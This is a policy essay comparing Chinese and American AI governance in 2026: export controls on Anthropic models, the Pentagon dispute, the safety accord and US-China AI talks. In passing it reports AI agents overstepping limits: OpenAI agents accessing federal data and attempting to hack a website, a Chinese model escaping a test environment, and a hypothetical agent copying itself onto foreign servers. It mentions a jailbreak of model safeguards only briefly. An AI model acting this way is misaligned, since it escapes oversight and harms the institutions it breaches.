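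The clearinghouse resembles the monitoring platform that Chen Yixin asked for three months later, although it deals with software flaws rather than AI risks in general. Trump describes the danger much more mildly than Chen. He writes that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but also introduces "new national security considerations". The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), again presents global leadership in AI as a main purpose.

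Lawyers and journalists disagreed about how much had changed. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treated the order as a reversal, while Pillsbury thought it preserved an "innovation-first" approach. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) took a middle position, calling the order voluntary in form but also the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. The cut from 90 days to 30 suggests that supporters of deregulation still win some disputes inside the White House. But a classified test by an intelligence agency is a large departure from the January 2025 order, and a developer who declined it could not be sure how officials would react.

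### How the government took two models offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export controls, which normally stop sensitive goods and technology from going abroad. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, saying it wanted to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Presumably it could not reliably sort its customers by nationality overnight.

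Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, which summarised that account, described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

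The models came back in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed about 100 approved government agencies and companies to use Mythos 5, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed to the return of Fable 5, according to Capacity (2026). Fortune (2026) quoted a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "worked with the US government to address risks". The department relaxed the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). AI researchers usually use that word for a system that does what people intend, but Lutnick used it to mean that a model should serve one country's interests, an idea that would also be familiar in Beijing.

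The directive did not formally contradict the June order. Trump had written only that the order's section on frontier models creates no licensing power, and a later section left departments' existing legal powers, including export control, untouched. But Anthropic in practice needed the government's permission to keep selling a product it had already launched.

The shutdown probably did not make anyone much safer. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that around the same time, OpenAI made its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and more capable, and that it beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. An open-source security researcher told Axios that limits on leading American models could leave defenders less able to anticipate threats. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at Americans for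 "cutting each other off left and right". Officials could answer that a known jailbreak is a good reason to stop and fix a model, regardless of what competitors sell. But that argument supports a short pause for everyone better than it supports a rule about nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

### The Pentagon's quarrel and the NSA's request

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The company had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might compromise military systems.

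Courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and a parallel designation under a different law. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

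In this dispute the company wanted limits on AI and the government did not, which fits the deregulatory framing. But the government also punished the company for setting those limits, and that is inconsistent with leaving business alone. The appeals court majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Chinese officials have a similar worry about foreign suppliers.

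The quarrel has not ended cooperation. Singer argues in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that the government's adoption of advanced AI still relies on companies such as Anthropic.

In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency also wanted any further work done by a small team coordinating with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop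 their models from helping develop new attacks.

As reported, this was a request, and the companies could decline part of it. It still shows an American intelligence agency trying to decide which research private laboratories do, and who does it. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The NSA also both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so the public cannot easily tell which job a request for secrecy serves.

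### Why Trump refused to slow down

When asked in September about calls by Dario Amodei and other company leaders to slow down, Trump told reporters that America was leading China and "frankly I want to keep it that way", AFP reported. China's foreign ministry also rejected the idea that week, dismissing Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer.

Trump's reason depends on the size of the lead. In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put it at six to nine months. If he was right, the United States could spend part of that time on safety and still be ahead, so the lead is as much a reason to pause as a reason not to. Axios reported that Stanford's AI Index suggests Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality. If so, Trump's premise was already out of date. A better argument for refusing to pause is that nobody can yet verify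 that a rival has slowed down. Singer describes the science of verification as nascent.

The president's refusal matters because companies would struggle to slow down without his support. Leicht explains the government would have to remove legal barriers to coordination, turn the industry's agreement into law so no developer could back out, and eventually extend it abroad. Some people argue Trump could also use competition law to stop the companies from coordinating.

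*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. The companies promised to ensure their technology behaves as intended, to fix problems promptly, and to have outside auditors check that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Officials had a new reason to want that last promise, because the news site Nextgov had just reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from two federal agencies and tried to hack the Education Department's website.

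Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It has no stated penalty for violations, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) noted that Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them. The White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

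Nine days earlier, a pharmaceutical worker in Shanghai had raised the usual objection in comments to AFP, saying she did not believe any business would impose restrictions on itself. She compared companies to drivers, who would never ask for "all red lights".

On the same day, Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that tells federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The new name does not reduce any risk, but the definition could matter if later rules depend on it.

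### What Congress and the states want

Members of Congress have proposed much more than the White House has. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which was law on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

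| Proposal | Sponsor or status | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, revised version | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

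The MONITOR Act comes closest to the Chinese idea of permission before launch. The SAFE AI Act goes further than anything Chen proposed, in China Daily's account, because officials would watch a model while the company was building it. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time when new models appear every few months.

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. To sign it, he would have to accept a mandatory approval system that he took care not to create in his June order.

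The states can act without his signature. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has ruled on that allegation yet. If California wins, other developers will have a financial reason to contain their agents better, even without a new federal rule. But a lawsuit comes after the damage and may take years to resolve, whereas a safety test could have found the problem in a week.

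### The two countries side by side

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What officials want to protect | Party rule and the socialist system first, along with development, infrastructure and data | American leadership in AI first, along with government networks and critical infrastructure |
| Where they see the threat | Hostile forces, foreign technology controls and careless users | Foreign rivals, criminals and burdensome state laws, and at times an American developer |
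| What they check before release | The content of training data and answers | Hacking ability, if the developer agrees |
| Who decides | The CAC and other central agencies, under the Party | The White House, the Commerce Department and the NSA, subject to courts, Congress and the states |
| Legal force | Binding rules for public services, guidance on severe risks | Voluntary federal tests, binding orders to single companies, binding laws in some states |
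| Political speech | Models must not produce forbidden political content | No general ban, but a policy against "ideological bias" in AI that federal agencies use |
| Open weights | Largely exempt from the rules, with light export licensing proposed | No federal permission needed to publish |

Officials in both countries rank another goal above public safety. Chen's is the survival of China's political system, and Trump's is his country's position in the world. This difference affects which AI products worry them. A chatbot that praises multi-party elections is a danger under Chinese doctrine but has no bearing on American dominance. Both governments worry about hackers in power stations, because an attack there would damage either goal.

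Both governments also see their main enemy as foreign. Chen fears that foreigners will use American models against China, while the Commerce Department feared any foreign use of them. Unlike Chen, the administration also openly names domestic opponents. Trump has accused state legislatures of holding back the AI industry and has fought one of the industry's leading companies.

China and the United States differ most in their checks before release. China's required tests cover a chatbot's answers but not hacking. American companies face no federal test of their chatbots' answers, and they can decline the NSA's classified test for hacking. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* argues that China is already equipped to deal with a model like Mythos. China does have the forms and an agency to receive them, but its required tests would not check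 such a model for hacking ability.

Central agencies make the decisions in China, and although they compete with one another, they answer to the same political leadership. American power is more divided, so the White House can support fast development while California sues a developer and senators draft a licensing law. This makes federal policy easier to resist. Anthropic took the government to court over the Pentagon's label and won one of two cases, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese laboratory publicly suing the military. The division also makes American policy harder for companies to predict.

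The contrast in legal force between China and the United States is not clear-cut. China's rules on public chatbots bind every provider, but its advice on severe risks is not binding, and neither is Trump's accord. The strongest federal measure of 2026 was a directive that Anthropic had to obey at once but that created no duty for anyone else.

The two systems differ most on political speech, although both governments believe that models reflect their makers' values, and both dislike the values they find. China makes companies test for forbidden opinions before the public can use a model. Trump objects to "ideological bias" in AI that federal agencies use, and he attacks state laws that might change a model's "truthful outputs". An American company can ignore his objections if it is willing to lose government customers, and its users can ask about anything they like. The American approach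 also carries some risk, because an official who decides which answers count as biased can favour his own party's opinions, but losing a contract is a much smaller penalty than losing permission to operate, as a company can in China.

The two governments have left almost the same gap on open weights. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier Chinese example, whose model is very good at hacking, were in San Francisco. It could choose whether to offer the model to the NSA for 30 days. It would have to follow state law, and it might worry about a lawsuit. But no federal rule would require a licence to publish the weights, and Trump ruled out using his June framework to create such a requirement. The Commerce Department could use export controls again, but it would have to act before the weights were published. It was able to stop access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic ran the model on servers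 it controlled. Neither government wants to give up open models, partly because each hopes other countries will build on its country's models.

### Is it a regulating China and a deregulating America?

The simple contrast with China is well supported when it comes to standing rules. No federal law requires American companies to follow anything like China's registration and labelling rules. The White House has gone to court against a state rule, signed an accord without penalties and turned down the industry's request to slow down. Its officials describe this approach as a choice. Trump's revocation of Biden's order also removed one of the few federal duties that frontier developers had.

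The case against this contrast starts with the most capable models, which worry both Chen and the NSA. The American government made a leading developer withdraw two of them and decided which organisations could regain access to one of them first. Chinese agencies are not known to have done the same to a leading Chinese model because of its hacking ability, and Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro although no published rule required it to. Chinese officials also promote innovation in terms that Trump's advisers could accept, and their rules leave research and open releases largely alone. The contrast is also based on the White House alone, although New York and California have binding laws on frontier models.

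The objections to a simple contrast with China are stronger for models that can hack than for nearly everything else, from companion apps to political content. Washington's approach is still deregulatory for most companies, because it has added hardly any general duties. For the few companies at the frontier, it is better described as discretionary, because officials step in when a particular model alarms them and negotiate a resolution in private.

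Discretion is useful when the technology changes every few months. The Commerce Department acted within days, while a Chinese departmental rule or an American law takes many months to write. But nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the government treated Anthropic fairly, or whether a company with better political connections would have kept its model online. A Chinese developer can look up the pass marks for its chatbot, whereas the NSA's threshold is classified and the next American developer will know only what the agency chooses to share about it.

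## Does the ministry's view help or hinder an agreement with the United States?

Chen Yixin published his article eleven days before Xi Jinping met Trump at the White House. The article and his ministry's later notice about runaway AI agents gave Chinese officials good reasons to talk to Washington about hacking and about AI that acts without orders. By September, American AI executives were asking for a slowdown, but a ministry this worried about foreign spies is likely to resist the inspections that a mutual slowdown would need.

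### The calls to slow down, and Beijing's answer

On Saturday 12 September, the day before Chen's article appeared, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his essay calling for AI development to slow so that safety research could catch up. He predicted that unless researchers agreed to slow down, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026) noted that Altman and Musk were both due to attend the state dinner for Xi.

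Amodei wrote that slowing down worldwide would require China's cooperation. In the same essay he wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and that Washington should keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. On Monday Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together.

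Guo's reply and Chen's article, which Rao (2026) put side by side in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, are less contradictory than they look. Chen thinks much of the danger comes from American models and American controls, so in his view slowing AI development would make China less safe.

Beijing also has a better argument than Guo's slogan. Amodei was asking China to show restraint while asking his own government to keep denying China chips, so China would be held back in two ways. Trump had said he meant to stay ahead. A Chinese official who heard all this in one weekend could reasonably suspect that "safety" was a new name for the policy Chen complains about, in which countries hold others back in the name of security.

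Some arithmetic strengthens the objection. The higher of David Sacks's June estimates put China nine months behind. If both countries halved their speed, Chinese developers would need eighteen months to reach the level American ones had already reached, so the shared speed limit would double the American lead in months. A ceiling would let China close the gap, because if both sides agreed to build nothing more powerful than today's best model, the Americans would stop and the Chinese would catch up. Beijing has reason to refuse the speed limit, and Trump, on his stated views, would refuse the ceiling.

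The objection shows that Amodei's terms were bad for China, but not that he was wrong about the agents. It also depends on American models being far more capable than Chinese ones, and Castillo and Chan report that by some measures Chinese models are just as capable. If so, both governments would give up less by slowing down than they suppose.

American officials make the matching argument about China. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins". These remarks make a serious point, which is that a lead works as insurance. If the United States slowed down and China secretly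 did not, a rival government would have the strongest models, and Washington might find out too late to do anything about it.

Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on the National Security Council, offers a good reply to both governments. In *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a ChinaTalk conversation from May 2026, he said the lesson he took from Mythos was that both countries become more vulnerable as models on either side become more capable. Some people in each country, he said, had instead imagined becoming so dominant that safety would matter less.

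In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept the core of the Chinese objection. They argue that China will never agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. The threat would give Beijing a reason to sign, but it would also support Chen's complaint, since Washington would be openly threatening to hold China back. It may also become less effective over time, since Chinese commentators widely believe that more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026).

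### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Both governments have at times been reluctant to talk. Gewirtz recalls that the Biden administration pushed to put AI safety on the leaders' agenda and at first got "a cold shoulder" from Beijing, which resented American export controls. China agreed to talk after seeing that the world expected leadership from the two strongest powers and that it had little to lose by talking. Trump's officials then mocked the idea of AI safety, but later changed their minds because of Mythos.

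When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two leaders agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* In a ChinaTalk conversation, Matt Sheehan said he thought the American side was pushing for the subject. Chinese state media later made a similar claim, adding that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race.

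The two governments' accounts of May already differed. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) found "a mutually useful ambiguity" in them, with Washington advertising deals, Beijing advertising a doctrine, and the two meaning different things by "stability".

The first AI talks took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry announced them on 24 September along with tariff cuts and a trade council, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It helps that trade officials meet often and have a working relationship. But they are not experts in how models break into networks, and they can easily end up trading a safety measure for a tariff concession. The commerce ministry's account does not mention Chen's ministry.

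Xi's state visit, from 23 to 25 September, produced the most concrete result so far. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House published nearly identical wording, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the Chinese version. The main difference is that the American text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", wherever the Chinese one uses "AI".

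The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list, published the next day, uses "AI" throughout. This small difference is a reason to read either side's claims carefully.

In a speech on 10 November, before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A Euronews headline from the same day, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as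 Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), suggests the two men were still far apart.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | In writing: next exchange "by November" | In writing: next exchange "in November" |
| Incident channel, September | In writing: agreed | In writing: agreed |
| The name "super intelligence" | The White House said both leaders accepted it | The written list has only "AI" |
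| Sharing test methods, November | Bessent expected it | Not in Xinhua's report of the meeting |
| Human control, November | Bessent: humans must take part in military decisions | In writing: AI should always remain "under human control", with nothing about the military |

### What did they agree about military AI?

The best-known result of the Shenzhen talks, a reported agreement on military AI, is also the least certain. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's published account contains only Xi's general call for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.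 relations* (Xiong, 2026), an edited version of Xinhua's report. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chooses its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Each government could also decide for itself what counted as "major".

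Bessent may have reported a real but private understanding, or he may have heard Xi repeat his usual sentence about human control and applied it to weapons himself. Chen treats military AI as a contest that the side with better algorithms will win, which gives China's armed forces a reason to prefer the vaguer statement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

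### Three readings of the warning

Analysts have written far more about Beijing's goals for AI talks than about Chen's goals for his article, but their views still help in judging three explanations of why he wrote it.

The simplest reading is that Chen was alarmed. In May, some people who dealt with Chinese officials told Sheehan that the officials saw Mythos as "just a new cyber thing", while others found them "pretty shook". Gewirtz thinks the Party under Xi plans for catastrophe more than any other regime he knows. Chen's paragraph on cyberattacks, which names two models, fits this reading well. His silence about Chinese models counts against it, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got out of a British test environment only the month before, and a minister worried about the technology itself might have mentioned that.

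The second explanation is domestic. Sheehan sees a pattern he calls "control, harness, govern" in how the Party has handled new technology. The Party first secures control over speech, then spreads the technology through the economy, then deals with the wider social effects. For the internet, these stages ran from censorship and the arrest of popular bloggers to privacy law and the crackdown on the big platforms. In May, he thought the third stage was just beginning for AI. Gewirtz also expects a broad crackdown on AI companies at some point, because censorship alone did not contain the risks of the internet giants.

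Chen's requests for new laws, tougher reviews and a monitoring platform fit the start of such a stage. There is less evidence that he also wants a larger role for the ministry, and neither Sheehan nor Gewirtz says he does. The ministry did not sign the main AI rules, and most of Chen's proposals would give it more to do. This suggests an opportunity to expand its role, but does not show that Chen intends to.

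The third explanation is that Chen was helping to bargain for chips. Björn Jerdén, who directs the Swedish National China Centre, lists easier access to American technology as one of Xi's four aims for the September visit in the collection *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0* (Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2026). Chen complained about export controls, which restrict that access, less than two weeks before the visit. But he writes for the same magazine every September, in Chinese, for readers who mostly work for the state, which would be an odd way to put pressure on Washington.

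| Reading | What it predicts | The record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Required hacking tests for Chinese models, and safety talks even without American concessions | Talks went ahead without concessions, but China had no required test |
| Domestic control | New AI laws and reviews, with the ministry signing them or running the platform | The main new draft, on exports, came from the commerce ministry |
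| Bargaining | Cooperation on AI only in return for easier access to chips | Cooperation continued while Washington tightened its controls |

Events give the least support to the reading that China is trading cooperation for concessions. Jerdén found that Washington announced no easing of export controls in September, yet China accepted both the dialogue and the incident channel. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Three days later Xi still called for closer coordination on AI risks, whereas a government trading its cooperation would have held some back.

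Chips may also matter less to these talks than Americans assume. Gewirtz points out that Chinese regulators were stopping laboratories from buying Nvidia's chips for fear of becoming dependent on them. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best chip it could buy with a licence. If the reported smuggling group exists, Beijing still wants the chips that Washington won't license, but it was not making AI talks conditional on getting them.

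The other two readings are compatible, since a minister can fear a new technology and also see it as a good reason to extend his ministry's work. The difference matters to an American negotiator mainly because an alarmed ministry would want to know what American testers have learned, while one seeking influence would want a veto over what Chinese testers share in return.

### Dangers the two countries could tackle together

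Criminal hackers threaten both countries. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, said in May that even if Chinese laboratories were nine months behind, they would eventually have a model like Mythos, and criminals anywhere might use it for ransomware attacks on water treatment plants. He added that by then the rest of the world might have repaired its software, leaving China as the easiest target. That gives Beijing a selfish and urgent reason to cooperate, since a Chinese model already rivalled Mythos at spotting software flaws by the end of June.

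Sheehan and Gewirtz disagree about how much Beijing worries about threats other than the American state. In what he called a "half-baked take", Sheehan said that Americans quickly imagine foreign terrorists misusing AI, while Chinese officials mostly fear the American state. Gewirtz thought Sheehan was underrating how much the Party feels under siege from every side. Chen's article gives Sheehan some support, because it attributes most of the harm to foreign governments and "hostile forces" and hardly mentions ordinary criminals.

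Chen's ministry would be an obvious Chinese partner for cooperation against hackers, but analysts also link it to break-ins abroad, and the NSA has a similar double role. Neither agency will hand over an unknown software flaw that it might want to use. They would give up much less by sharing information about a criminal gang.

Runaway agents are probably the best subject for an agreement, because no government gains from them. The German Marshall Fund's list of models that acted outside their tests in 2026 includes ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot, so neither country can present the problem as purely the other's. The ministry's view helps here. Its notice on the German wiki complained about slow disclosure, and about a week later the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, which is close to what the ministry had asked for.

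The channel is still mostly a promise. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November...* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that public statements do not identify who will staff it or what happens after an alert. If an American company's agents escaped a test and started copying themselves onto servers in Guangzhou, the company would have to notice and tell Washington, an official there would have to decide that the event was serious enough for an alert, and someone in Beijing would have to answer and know which regulator to contact. A delay at any step could make the warning useless. Sheehan had "very low expectations" of a hotline that each side would use immediately when something went wrong, partly because he doubted that any grand bargain was realistic.

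He would put the effort into regular technical meetings about how to test models for dangerous abilities. He says Chinese laboratories do much less of this testing than American ones because they spend their time on the content tests their government requires. American companies have few legal duties, he says, and have put more work into voluntary safety tests. Americans should want Chinese testing to improve, since a dangerous Chinese model could hurt them too.

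Sheehan acknowledges that someone who learns how to test a model for an ability may also learn how to build that ability. A good test of hacking skill, for example, includes hard problems and a way of scoring answers, and a developer could train a model on both. He thinks the two sides could still share fairly general information, such as which dangers they test for and how they judge the results, without handing over the tests. The NSA's test is classified, so the Americans would probably have to start with methods that companies have already published.

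### What political security rules out

The two governments agreed to report "AI incidents" without publishing a definition, and they tend to understand the term differently. China's emergency guidelines count harmful content as an AI incident. Under Chen's doctrine, a convincing fake video of Party leaders made with an American model would be a serious one. Most American officials would call the same video free speech, or at worst a matter for the platform that carried it.

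If China reported videos like that through the channel, Washington would soon stop taking its reports seriously. Beijing would respond the same way if Washington used the channel to complain about Chinese accounts posing as American voters, which Beijing denies running. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested that the two countries first establish a way to define urgent safety concerns, and share AI research. A short list of concerns that excluded content would let both countries deal with hacking and runaway agents without requiring China to give up censorship or America to give up free speech.

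Even if an agreement left out content, the ministry would still object to foreigners learning too much. Former American officials argue that AI talks serve US security because they offer insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That argument is sensible in Washington, but it gives a counter-intelligence officer in Beijing a reason to keep Chinese experts out of the talks or to strictly limit what they can say.

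How much the ministry's view matters depends on what an agreement has to verify. When one government warns the other about an escaped agent, the recipient can check its own networks to see whether the warning is true. Exchanging test methods requires some trust but no inspectors. A slowdown, however, would require each side to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were and whether they were being used to train a new model. The ministry would see foreign inspectors in a Chinese data centre as close to a spy ring, and American companies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors.

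Sales records would not be enough to establish how much computing power Chinese companies have either. These companies have rented computing power abroad, and if the ministry did help smuggle chips into China, an American estimate based on legal sales would be too low. Such smuggling would be one reason to want inspectors, and the ministry is the agency that would object to them most strongly.

Before the September summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries weren't ready to slow down but still had plenty to talk about. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could use that meeting to announce who answers the incident channel and which incidents require a call, which would make the channel more useful without requiring inspections.
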